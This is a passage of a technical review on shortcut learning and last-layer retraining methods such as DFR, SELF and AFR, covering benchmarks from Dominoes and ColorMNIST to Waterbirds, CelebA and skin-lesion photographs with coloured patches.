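Neural networks often rely on an easy feature and ignore a harder one that predicts the label just as well, a tendency called simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues demonstrated an extreme form of it in 2020 with two-part images known as Dominoes. Kirichenko and colleagues used the same kind of image to test whether the network had failed to learn the harder feature or had learned it but ignored it in the last layer.

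The top half of each image is a handwritten 0 or 1 from the MNIST collection, which even a linear classifier can tell apart. The bottom half determines the label and comes in three versions:

- **MNIST-MNIST:** a handwritten 7 or 9.
- **MNIST-Fashion:** a small picture of a coat or a dress.
- **MNIST-CIFAR:** a small photograph of a car or a truck.

In the training data, the digit on top agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small ResNet-20 from random weights on each combination. They then fitted a new last layer on held-out images in which all four pairings of top and bottom were equally common. They call the worst-group accuracy of this classifier the decoded accuracy, since it measures how well a last layer can classify the bottom half from the frozen features.

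When the shortcut matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, the decoded accuracy on all three datasets almost matched that of a network trained and tested on bottom halves alone. The extractor therefore learned the harder feature even when the shortcut failed in only 1% of training images.

At 100%, the original networks used only the digit and had a worst-group accuracy of zero. The decoded accuracy was still 99% on MNIST-MNIST and high on MNIST-Fashion. On MNIST-CIFAR, the new last layer could barely distinguish cars from trucks.

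High decoded accuracy doesn't prove that the network learned the harder feature from these images. An extractor trained to tell 0 from 1 has to compute strokes and outlines, which may also help tell coats from dresses. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the easy top half alone, then fitted a last layer on a balanced set of complete images as before.

| Bottom half | Decoded accuracy, network trained on the easy half alone | Decoded accuracy, network trained on both halves at 100% |
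|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | About the same as the control |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | About the same as the control |

Only the first row is evidence that a network learned the harder feature despite a perfect shortcut. The repair also works for coats and dresses, but a network never trained on clothes would have provided equally good features. For cars and trucks, both networks score close to the 50% expected from guessing. At 95% and 99%, the decoded accuracy beat the control on all three datasets, so the networks did learn from the bottom half in those cases.

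A network trained with a perfect shortcut may still learn some features of the harder image. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, combined digits with CIFAR photographs from four classes. In training, automobiles and cats always appeared with one digit, and trucks and dogs with another. The digit and the distinction between vehicles and animals were therefore enough to identify the class.

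When Du paired digits and photographs freely, the network's accuracy was 49.2%. It mistook cats for dogs and automobiles for trucks, but still got the broad category right 96.8% of the time. DFR raised the accuracy to 68.1%, about halfway to the 87.8% of a network trained on the photographs alone. The extractor had learned to distinguish the broad categories, as the training task required, but had only partly learned to distinguish the classes within them. Du warns that such extreme cases may be hard to find outside synthetic data.

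Problems can also arise when training data is limited or when the shortcut is about as complex as the core feature. According to *Complexity Matters*, the neurons may then fail to divide into a core set and a spurious set, which leaves the last layer with neurons that mix the two features.

### Coloured digits

ColorMNIST has five classes, each made up of two digits (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) and each with its own colour. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on it and varied the share of training digits that had their class's colour. In the retraining and test data, the colours were random.

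| Correlation of colour and class | Standard training, worst group | DFR, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | Not applicable |
| 0.8 | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.9 | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.995 | 0% | 80.4% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 77.3% |

DFR stays within three points of the network trained without the correlation as long as the correlation is no higher than 0.95. At 0.995 it is 14 points behind, and removing the last exceptions to the correlation widens the gap by only three more points.

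The number of exceptions helps explain the drop. With about 54,000 training images, a correlation of 0.95 leaves 2,700 digits in the wrong colour, or about 135 for each of the 20 mismatched pairings of class and colour. A correlation of 0.995 leaves about 270, which is 13 or 14 per pairing. With so few exceptions, the network can fit them or get them wrong without learning much more about the shapes of digits.

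Standard training scores zero in the last two rows, but a last layer can still classify at least 77.3% of every group correctly, compared with 20% for guessing among five classes. Some of that accuracy may come from general-purpose features, as it did for the coats and dresses. The series has no control like the easy-half one, such as a network trained only to recognise colours.

### Where the bird features came from

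Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how the extractor was trained. In one version, the ResNet-50 was trained from random weights on only the benchmark's own training set. In another, it was pretrained on ImageNet, and the benchmark was used only to fit the last layer.

| Training of the extractor | Waterbirds, worst group after DFR | CelebA, worst group after DFR |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the benchmark | 92.9% | 88.3% |
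| The benchmark only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |

Without ImageNet pretraining, DFR's accuracy on Waterbirds is barely above chance. With ImageNet features alone, it is only about four points below that of the full procedure. Most of the usable bird features therefore came from pretraining, and training on the skewed bird pictures only improved them. This probably also explains most of the earlier finding that a network trained entirely on matching backgrounds could still recognise birds on grey.

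CelebA gives the opposite result. A network trained only on the skewed portraits did almost as well as the pretrained one, so standard training taught it about hair colour despite the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of Waterbirds, whose 4,800 training pictures are too few for learning good features from scratch. ImageNet's content probably matters too, since it has dozens of bird classes and none for hair colour.

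Training on the benchmark can damage features that were already good. Ye and colleagues tested their theory about noise by flipping some of the Waterbirds labels. The background disagrees with the original label in 5% of training pictures, so once more than 5% of labels are flipped, the background predicts the training label more reliably than the bird does. They fitted last layers on the trained network and on the untouched ImageNet features, then tested both on correct labels.

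| Labels flipped | Worst group, features trained on Waterbirds | Worst group, ImageNet features |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 93.1% |

(These figures are higher than those of Kirichenko and colleagues partly because Ye and colleagues used only two groups, one for each background.)

Training goes from helping to hurting between 4% and 6%, as the theory predicts. On Dominoes images, which pair a digit with a CIFAR picture, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12, depending on which half had the noisier labels. The CelebA results fit the theory less well. Ye and colleagues adjusted the data so that gender disagreed with hair colour in 6% of cases, but training still helped by half a point when they flipped 10% of the labels. The ImageNet features may be so poorly suited to hair colour that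 training on even badly labelled portraits improves them.

### Larger pretrained networks

If most of the bird features come from pretraining, a better pretrained network should make the repair more effective. We can check this with three papers that applied DFR to networks pretrained on far larger and more varied collections than ImageNet. *$A^2$* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) used DINOv2, a family of networks trained on images without labels. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) used CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learn by matching images to captions. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) used two other versions of CLIP. In the table, a plain last layer is one fitted without balancing the groups.

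| Pretrained network | Plain last layer, Waterbirds worst group | DFR, Waterbirds worst group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | – | 73.2% | *Project-Probe-Aggregate* |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | – | 89.7% | *Project-Probe-Aggregate* |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.6% | 91.3% | Zaazou and Thomas |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 67.4% | 92.2% | Zaazou and Thomas |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 72.7% | 90.4% | Rammohan and colleagues |
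| DINOv2 ViT-B | – | 94.0% | Rammohan and colleagues |
| DINOv2 ViT-G | 92.8% | 96.4% | Rammohan and colleagues |

The same repair gives results from 73.2% to 96.4%, depending on the features. Differences of a point or two between papers mean little because the set-ups differ, but within the DINOv2 family the result rises steadily with network size. The largest network, with 1.1 billion parameters, reaches 92.8% with a plain last layer, which is almost the same as DFR achieved in 2022 with a ResNet-50 trained on the birds.

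But large-scale pretraining doesn't remove the shortcut by itself. With a last layer trained the standard way, CLIP and SigLIP 2 do no better than the 2022 ResNet-50 did after standard training, and DFR adds 25 to 30 points. Zaazou and Thomas also built a harder task, in which the classifier must identify a person's gender and the shortcut is a stereotypical setting such as a kitchen. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 23.4% to 66.8% with CLIP and from 32.3% to 71.4% with SigLIP 2.

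Waterbirds is now so easy that it no longer distinguishes the best networks from one another. Rammohan and colleagues tested DFR on Spawrious, a benchmark of dog breeds on misleading backgrounds. On the hardest version they tried, DFR with the largest DINOv2 network reached 73.9%, compared with 52.4% for the plain layer. On a set of cats and dogs in varied surroundings, DFR did slightly worse than the plain layer, with 74.2% against 76.8%.

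Training a strong network further on the task can also make it less robust to changes in background. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) describes a DINOv2 network whose accuracy on ordinary bird photographs rose by 2% after further training on them, but which did worse than the frozen version on birds with swapped backgrounds.

A perfect shortcut remains a serious obstacle. When Zaazou and Thomas removed all mismatched pictures from Waterbirds, the plain last layers fell to 24.5% with CLIP and 21.9% with SigLIP 2. They didn't run DFR, because it needs examples from every group and the validation data had no mismatched pictures either. In the Dominoes and ColorMNIST tests, by contrast, the correlation was perfect only in the extractor's training data, and the last layer always had balanced data. Zaazou and Thomas overcame the problem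 by retraining the whole image network on birds pasted onto random backgrounds. A plain last layer then reached 91.8% with CLIP and 92.7% with SigLIP 2. The pasted pictures came from the same bird and background collections as Waterbirds, which probably helped.

### Backgrounds in ordinary photographs

ImageNet also contains shortcuts, although nobody planted them. Most of its pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding the fish. Kirichenko and colleagues used ImageNet-9, a subset sorted into nine broad classes, to measure how much classifiers rely on backgrounds. In one version of it, called Mixed-Rand, each object appears on a background from a randomly chosen class.

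A last layer fitted on 45,000 ordinary ImageNet-9 pictures, using the frozen features of an ImageNet ResNet-50, classified 92% of objects correctly on plain black backgrounds but only 86% on random ones. The features evidently captured the objects, but the random backgrounds interfered with classification. Refitting the last layer on Mixed-Rand pictures, which place objects on random backgrounds, significantly improved accuracy on random backgrounds, on black, and on paintings used as backgrounds. When the retraining set also included ordinary pictures, accuracy on ordinary photographs barely fell.

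Kirichenko and colleagues ran two further checks of how much the network still relied on the background. First, they gave each object seven different backgrounds, including plain colours and paintings. The prediction stayed the same in 87.5% of cases before the repair and 92.4% after it, or 93.1% with the mixed retraining set. Second, they counted how often the network gave a Mixed-Rand picture the class of its background instead of its object, and report that this fell from 14.8% to 11.2%. The exact figures are doubtful, because an accuracy of 86% before the repair means that only 14% of predictions were wrong, which is less than the reported 14.8%.

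More pretraining doesn't reliably help here. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* compares accuracy on objects shown against backgrounds from their own class with accuracy on objects shown against random backgrounds. The gap was larger for DINOv2-style networks than for networks trained only on ImageNet with modern methods, even though DINOv2 does very well on Waterbirds. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports that pretrained networks with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary pictures can differ in how much accuracy they lose when the background changes. Accuracy on ordinary pictures is therefore a poor way to choose a feature extractor for last-layer retraining.

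### Texture and shape

Texture is harder to remove than background. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues made images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly answered "cat", while standard networks mostly answered "elephant". Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. To raise it, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on stylised ImageNet, in which a program repaints each photograph in the style of a painting so that texture no longer reveals the class.

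Kirichenko and colleagues kept the feature extractor of an ImageNet ResNet-50 and fitted only the last layer on the stylised pictures. The last column is for ImageNet-C, which contains photographs damaged by noise, blur and similar effects.

| Network | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Last layer refitted on stylised images | 34.0% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
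| Last layer refitted on both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 40.7% |
| Fully trained on stylised images | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Fully trained on both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |

Refitting on stylised images closes about a fifth of the gap in shape bias between 21.4% and 81.4%, and lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by 11 points. The remaining gap can't be due to a shortage of data, because the new layer was trained on 1.2 million stylised images. Refitting on both kinds of image achieves three quarters of the gain in shape bias and lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points. The mixed refit raised the shape bias of a larger vision transformer by less, from 36% to 39.9%, but did not reduce its accuracy on ImageNet.

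The features themselves probably limit the gain. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Hermann and colleagues trained classifiers to identify shape or texture from the frozen layers of ImageNet networks. In a ResNet-50, these classifiers identified shape with 66.2% accuracy and texture with 80.9% just before the final pooling step, which averages each feature over the whole picture. Accuracy for shape fell after pooling, and the last layer receives only the pooled features.

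Recent work casts doubt on the shape-bias score. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the conflicting images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that what counts as texture includes pieces of outline. They removed one cue at a time instead. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports a texture reliance of 0.49 for a ResNet-50 on a revised benchmark, compared with 0.77 on the original.

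The score can also rise without any improvement in how a network handles shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing background texture from the test images raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as stylised training did. The increase from 21.4% to 34.0% may therefore mean that the new last layer gives less weight to texture, not that it makes better use of shape. Accuracy on damaged photographs fell by three points after the stylised refit, which fits that reading.

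## Retraining without group labels, and where the gain comes from

DFR needs group labels, which are often hard to get because nobody knows the shortcut in advance or because marking it in every retraining example costs too much. Several methods therefore try to use only the class labels, which usually come with the dataset, and the network's own predictions.

### Balancing the classes instead of the groups

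The simplest version comes from LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. They kept the DFR procedure but balanced the classes instead of the groups. CelebA, with 138,503 training portraits of people who aren't blond and 24,267 of people who are, can illustrate the three usual ways of balancing classes:

- **Subsetting** discards non-blond portraits at random until 24,267 are left.
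- **Upsampling** keeps every portrait but draws each blond one 5.7 times as often.
- **Upweighting** keeps every portrait and multiplies the loss on each blond one by 5.7.

On average, upsampling and upweighting have the same effect on the loss. LaBonte and colleagues used upsampling.

Balancing the classes also changes the groups' shares of the data, by an amount that depends on how the groups are spread within each class. The shares below are calculated from the group sizes in the validation sets, half of which served as retraining data. The last three columns give worst-group accuracy.

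| Benchmark | Smallest group, as drawn | Smallest group, classes balanced | Share if groups were equal | Unbalanced refit | Class-balanced refit | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11.1% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CivilComments | 4.7% | 18.6% | 25.0% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 3.0% | 25.0% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 0.7% | 16.7% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

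(The DFR figures are from LaBonte and colleagues' own implementation. Their version of CivilComments merges all mentions of groups of people into one yes-or-no attribute, which leaves four groups instead of 16 and gives higher scores.)

Class balancing does as well as DFR when it also balances the groups. It does this on Waterbirds because each class in the validation set has as many land as water backgrounds, so the Waterbirds result makes class balancing look better than it is. On MultiNLI, the classes are already equal, so class balancing changes nothing.

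CelebA lies in between. Blond men are still only 3% of the class-balanced data, yet worst-group accuracy rises by 32 points. Once the classes are balanced, even a few examples of the rare group can improve accuracy substantially. In a separate test, LaBonte and colleagues started with 92 portraits from each of the four groups and replaced some of the blond men with blond women. Worst-group accuracy was 44.1% before retraining, and rose to 61.1% with about two blond men, 78.2% with 23 and 88.7% with all 92.

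Class-balanced retraining needs no group labels. LaBonte and colleagues fixed its settings in advance, so they didn't need group labels to choose them either.

### Labelling the examples on which two networks disagree

For datasets like CelebA, LaBonte and colleagues proposed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which looks for rare-group examples without being told which they are. Its best version overall works as follows:

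1. Train the network in the standard way and save a copy from early in training.
2. Run both copies on held-out examples, which need no labels yet.
3. Pick the examples on which the two copies' predicted probabilities differ most.
4. Obtain class labels for those examples only.
5. Continue training the final network's last layer on them, with balanced classes, starting from its old weights.

The earlier toy classifier shows why disagreement between the final network and an early copy can reveal the rare groups. Suppose the final network scores a picture as c + 2s and the early copy scores it as 2c + s, where c is the bird and s the background. For a waterbird on water, both scores are 3. For a waterbird on land, the final network gives −1 and the early copy gives +1. The copies disagree only where the bird and the background conflict, and it doesn't matter which copy relies more on the background.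 LaBonte and colleagues prove a general version, assuming that both copies have identical features and the same total weight on core feature and shortcut.

Just Train Twice (JTT) retrains the whole network with extra weight on examples that an early copy got wrong. Like other older methods, it assumes that the early copy is more biased than later ones. On CivilComments, the early copy was less biased, and worst-group accuracy fell as training went on.

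SELF reached 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA, 79.1% on CivilComments and 70.7% on MultiNLI. Compared with class-balanced retraining, it gained 10 points on CelebA and 6 on MultiNLI, with no real change on the other two. It used 20 to 500 class labels from held-out sets of 600 to 41,231 examples.

But SELF does need group labels to choose the number of examples, the learning rate and when to save the early copy. LaBonte and colleagues used the other half of the validation set for this. SELF still worked well with 1% of those group labels, which is six pictures on Waterbirds.

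### Weighting examples by how badly the network predicts them

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) goes about the same task without picking examples. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train the network on 80% of the training data and refit the last layer on the other 20%, with a weight on each example's loss. The weight of example i is

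μᵢ ∝ β_y · exp(−γ·pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the original network gave to the example's true class, β_y is one divided by the number of retraining examples in that class, and γ sets how strongly the weights favour badly predicted examples. AFR computes the weights once and then leaves them alone.

With γ = 4, two examples from the same class with p = 0.2 and p = 0.9 have weights in the ratio exp(−0.8)/exp(−3.6) = exp(2.8), so the badly predicted example counts about 16 times as much. If that example were a blond portrait and the other were not, β would multiply the ratio by another 5.7, to about 94. With γ = 0, the exponential equals 1 and AFR becomes class-balanced retraining by upweighting.

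AFR has to retrain on examples the network hasn't seen. On its own training data, the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1 for nearly every example, so the weights within a class would be almost equal. On new data it does worse on the rare groups. AFR is meant to fix this problem, and it uses that difference to set the weights. On Waterbirds with γ = 4.4, the four groups make up 73%, 4%, 1% and 22% of the training data but received 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight. AFR can also add a penalty of λ times the squared distance between the new last layer and the old one, so that retraining doesn't sacrifice performance on the common groups.

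| Benchmark | Standard training, worst / mean | AFR, worst / mean | DFR, worst / mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% / 97.3% | 90.4% / 94.2% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
| CelebA | 47.2% / 95.6% | 82.0% / 91.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% / 82.4% | 73.4% / 81.4% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
| CivilComments, 16 groups | 57.4% / 92.6% | 68.7% / 89.8% | 70.1% / 87.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 4.4% / 95.3% | 56.0% / 70.1% | 59.8% / 64.2% |

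In the X-ray task, the label is pneumonia and the shortcut is which of two collections the scan came from. Retraining lowers mean accuracy by 25 points on this task, far more than on the other benchmarks.

AFR's Waterbirds result is more impressive than those of class-balanced retraining and SELF, because its retraining set was as skewed as the training set. But Qiu and colleagues still used group labels in the validation data to choose γ, λ and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy. About five labelled Waterbirds pictures were nearly enough for this tuning, while DFR fitted on the same five did worse than standard training.

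Without tuning, worst-group accuracy depends a good deal on γ. After 100 steps without the penalty, it was 72.3% on Waterbirds for γ = 1 and 84.4% for γ = 4. On CelebA it was 81.1% for γ = 2 and 61.0% for γ = 8. Someone without any group labels would usually improve on standard training, but couldn't tell by how much or which γ to pick.

CelebA also shows a limit of any method that works from predictions alone. Blond women are the second-worst group and far outnumber blond men, so giving more weight to badly predicted blond portraits also raises the women's share. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to find the best weights from the original predictions and the class labels, but even these weights couldn't balance the groups. The same refit reached 86% with weights computed from the true group labels.

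### A gain without any new data

AFR and SELF are designed to find the rare groups. LaBonte and colleagues also reported a gain that seemed not to require finding them. They split the ordinary training set at random, trained the network on 95% of it with balanced classes, and refitted the last layer on the remaining 5%, again with balanced classes. Rare groups were equally scarce in both parts. For comparison, they trained a network on all of the data, and also refitted its last layer on data it had already seen.

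| Benchmark | Whole network, all data | Last layer refitted on the same data | Last layer refitted on a held-out 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 71.0% | 72.4% |
| CelebA | 66.3% | 66.9% | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | 60.2% | 61.9% | 80.7% |
| MultiNLI | 67.4% | 67.0% | 64.4% |

On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose by 20 points with no extra data or labels, although the paper's text gives the largest gain as 17%. LaBonte and colleagues called this a "free lunch" but did not settle why it happened. The middle column offers a possible clue, since the refit helped only when it used data the network had not seen.

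### The first explanation: collapsed features and wide margins

In 2025, Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte and Muthukumar, tried to explain the gain. Their first hypothesis combined two known effects.

One possible explanation for the gain is neural collapse. Late in training, the features of all training examples in a class can shrink towards the class average. Most waterbirds in the training data are on water, so their average features would largely reflect the water background, and a last layer fitted to such averages would be biased. Collapse doesn't carry over to new data, so the groups would be spread out again in the held-out examples used for refitting.

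The other effect comes from gradient descent. When a linear classifier can separate the data and its weights aren't penalized, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually moves it towards the maximum-margin solution, the boundary farthest from the nearest example. Chaudhuri and colleagues had shown in 2023 that under certain conditions this boundary also has the best worst-group accuracy. So the refit might remove the shortcut simply by finding the widest margin on uncollapsed features.

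Neither half held up. To test for collapse, Hill and colleagues measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between them:

NC₁ = (1/K) · tr(Σ_within · Σ_between⁺)

Here K is the number of classes, the two Σ are covariance matrices, ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. NC₁ goes to zero under full collapse. Storing the two matrices for the CivilComments network would take 425 gigabytes of memory, so they estimated the diagonal sum from products with a few random vectors, which took about 4 megabytes. NC₁ dropped in the first few passes, then stayed roughly level on all four benchmarks, even when training ran more than three times as long as usual. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

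The margin half failed because the refit did not reach the maximum-margin solution. Even after ten times the normal number of steps, the last layer still pointed in a clearly different direction. Theory predicts this, because the worst-case distance shrinks only like ln(ln t)/ln t after t steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million lowers that expression by about a third.

Hill and colleagues also checked whether groups with a wider margin in the held-out data had higher test accuracy, and found correlations from −0.14 to 0.53. This is weaker evidence than the slow convergence, which is enough on its own to reject the hypothesis. The correlations come from three training runs, and the definition of the margin leaves out misclassified examples, which matter most for a group with low accuracy.

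### Controlling the group balance directly

The second hypothesis is that the refit helps when its data has a better balance of groups than the data used for standard training. Hill and colleagues tested this by controlling the group ratio, which is the size of the smaller group in each class divided by the size of the larger. They used ratios of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 in both the training and the retraining data, and kept the classes equal in size and the total amount of data fixed. The network without a refit was also trained on the retraining data, so neither network had more examples.

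Retraining brought a substantial gain only when its data had a higher ratio than the original training data, and it did harm when the ratio was lower. A last layer refitted at a given ratio scored about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio. The two sets of worst-group accuracies therefore rose and fell together across the five ratios:

| Benchmark | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
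| CivilComments | 0.997 | 0.995 to 0.999 |
| Waterbirds | 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| MultiNLI | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.87 |
| CelebA | 0.74 | 0.35 to 0.93 |

The CelebA figures are the least reliable. *Group Robustness under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a Georgia Tech master's thesis by one of Hill's co-authors, reports a CelebA correlation above 0.99, but the detailed table contradicts this. Correlations over so few ratios are weak evidence by themselves, but the direct comparisons support the same conclusion, and a small vision transformer showed the same pattern on the two image benchmarks.

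Hill and colleagues found that, without class balancing, a refit on data as unbalanced as the training data either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of its earlier value on every benchmark. The 2023 results were similar. With no balancing in either stage, a refit changed worst-group accuracy from 44.5% to 45.4% on CelebA, from 59.1% to 54.7% on CivilComments and from 69.1% to 64.5% on MultiNLI. Only Waterbirds gained more than one percentage point, rising from 81.6% to 87.5%, and its held-out data was the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set.

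So retraining on new data is not enough to remove a shortcut. AFR and class-balanced retraining on CivilComments are consistent with this, because both also change the balance between groups. AFR's weights shift it towards the rare groups, and on CivilComments, balancing the classes brings the groups close to equal.

### How full training spoils class balancing

That doesn't explain the 20 points on CivilComments, because both sides of that comparison used balanced classes. The explanation is in the network without the refit. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained whole networks with each of the three balancing methods. On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting made worst-group accuracy collapse during training until it was no better than without balancing.

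LaBonte and colleagues blame overfitting to the rarest group. CelebA has only 1,387 blond men in its training set, and upsampling shows each of them 5.7 times as often, so a large network can memorise them instead of learning what blond hair looks like on a man. Training for about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA made the collapse worse, and well-chosen early stopping seemed to prevent it.

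Subsetting avoids the repetition and worked well on CelebA, where it keeps every blond man. On Waterbirds it lowered worst-group accuracy, because one of the rare groups, landbirds on water, belongs to the larger class. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves about 56 of the 184 in that group. Whether subsetting helps therefore depends on which classes the rare groups belong to, which someone without group labels doesn't know.

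The free lunch had used upsampling to train the whole network. On CivilComments this gave 60.2%, slightly below the 63.8% of a network trained without class balancing, so the refit was compared with a baseline that balancing had not improved. Hill and colleagues found that a class-balanced refit can bring such a network up to the level of the best class-balanced full training. Better group balance therefore explains only part of the gain here. Both stages had the same nominal balance, but the refit could benefit from it because frozen features leave much less room for memorising individual examples.

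The problem can also affect the last layer. When Hill and colleagues balanced the data by group, subsetting gave consistently better DFR results on CelebA than upsampling or upweighting, much as Kirichenko and colleagues had found. In LaBonte and colleagues' 2023 experiments, however, subsetting and upsampling performed almost equally on CelebA, at 88.1% and 87.0%. The three teams fitted the last layer differently, so how much repetition hurts probably depends on the details of the fit.

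Zhang's thesis brings together the 2024 and 2025 results and recommends mixture balancing, a compromise from the 2024 paper. This method discards part of the larger class, then upsamples the smaller one until the two are balanced. On CelebA, for instance, one could cut the non-blond portraits to 72,801, three times the number of blond ones, and then draw each blond portrait three times as often as each non-blond one, instead of 5.7 times. This keeps more of the larger class than subsetting does and repeats the smaller class less than upsampling alone.

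Mixture balancing beat all three standard methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA it reduced the collapse but did not beat subsetting, although Zhang says in one place that it is better or comparable on every dataset. These experiments trained the whole network, so they are evidence about how to prepare a network for last-layer retraining, not about the retraining itself.

### What group balance leaves unexplained

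Some results don't fit the group-balance account neatly. On CelebA, only 2% of the examples that SELF picked by disagreement were blond men, yet worst-group accuracy was about 84%. Picking the examples that the network got most wrong raised the share of blond men to 25% but gave almost the same accuracy. On CivilComments, 51% of the most badly predicted examples came from the worst group, compared with 24% of those picked by disagreement, but retraining on them gave lower worst-group accuracy, 64% compared with 79%.

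One reason is that badly predicted examples include many that no last layer can get right. On CivilComments, the layer refitted to examples chosen this way classified 0.4% of them correctly. Some of these examples may be mislabelled, and others may need features that the network never learned. AFR runs the same risk when γ is large.

Even random selection did well. On CelebA, continuing to train the last layer on a few randomly chosen examples gave 80.2%, compared with 73.7% for a class-balanced refit on the whole held-out set. The results varied by about six points between runs, and LaBonte and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings for the random version but not for the full refit, which could account for much of the difference.

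Making the groups equal in size also isn't always best. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy fall as the groups approached equal size. They attribute this to the benchmark needing more examples from the common groups. They expect last-layer methods without group labels to do about as well as DFR at best, and the results so far are mostly consistent with this.

Recent work still uses group labels. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) infers groups from how close each example is to the average of its class and uses them to train the whole network, but it then fits the last layer on validation data with true group labels.

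## Skin lesions photographed beside coloured patches

DFR needs examples from every group, but some medical collections have no examples of one group. For example, in the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive of close-up skin lesion photographs, nearly half of the benign lesions have a large coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby. According to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), the patches come from a study of moles in children. No malignant lesion has a patch, so a network can learn that a patch means a harmless lesion.

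In 2023, Le and colleagues tested DFR on 17,881 benign and 2,513 malignant pictures from this archive. Of the benign pictures, 8,349 had a patch.

### Making the missing group

The pictures of malignant lesions with patches were made using a method from *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021). A program finds the patch in a benign picture by its colour, cuts it out and pastes it into a malignant picture. The retraining set had 60 pictures from each of the four groups, and all 60 malignant pictures with patches were made this way.

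The test set also needed pasted patches. It appears to contain the same malignant lesions twice, once as photographed and once with a patch. Only 479 malignant pictures were left after 1,914 were used for training and 120 for retraining, but the test set has 958, twice as many.

### More cancers found, more false alarms

The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the figures are averages over five runs.

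| Group | Before | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Average | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Le and colleagues report a gain of 21 points in worst-group accuracy because they track the group that was worst before the repair, malignant lesions without a patch. After the repair, the worst group is benign lesions without a patch. By the usual definition, which compares the lowest group accuracy before and after, worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%.

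On pictures without patches, the share of cancers missed fell from 36% to 14%, while the share of benign lesions flagged as cancer rose from 6% to 22%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how common cancer is. If 200 of 1,000 such lesions were malignant, the repaired network would find 43 more cancers and raise 133 more false alarms. If only 20 were malignant, it would find about four more cancers and raise 162 more false alarms.

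Lowering the original network's decision threshold might have achieved a similar trade without DFR. Half of the retraining set was malignant, compared with 12% of the training set, and that alone shifts predictions towards "malignant". If the original network's scores for lesions without patches form two bell curves of equal width, one per class, then a threshold low enough to get 77.7% of the benign lesions right would have caught about 88% of the cancers, slightly more than DFR did. Le and colleagues did not make this comparison, so the gain on pictures without patches is weak evidence that the new weights are better.

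### A new clue in the retraining data

The two malignant rows in the table seem to contain the same lesions, so comparing them also shows how a patch affects the network's predictions. Before the repair, pasting in a patch did not change accuracy on average, although accuracy with patches varied by about five points between runs. This is surprising, because a network that has learned to associate patches with harmless lesions should miss more cancers when a patch is present.

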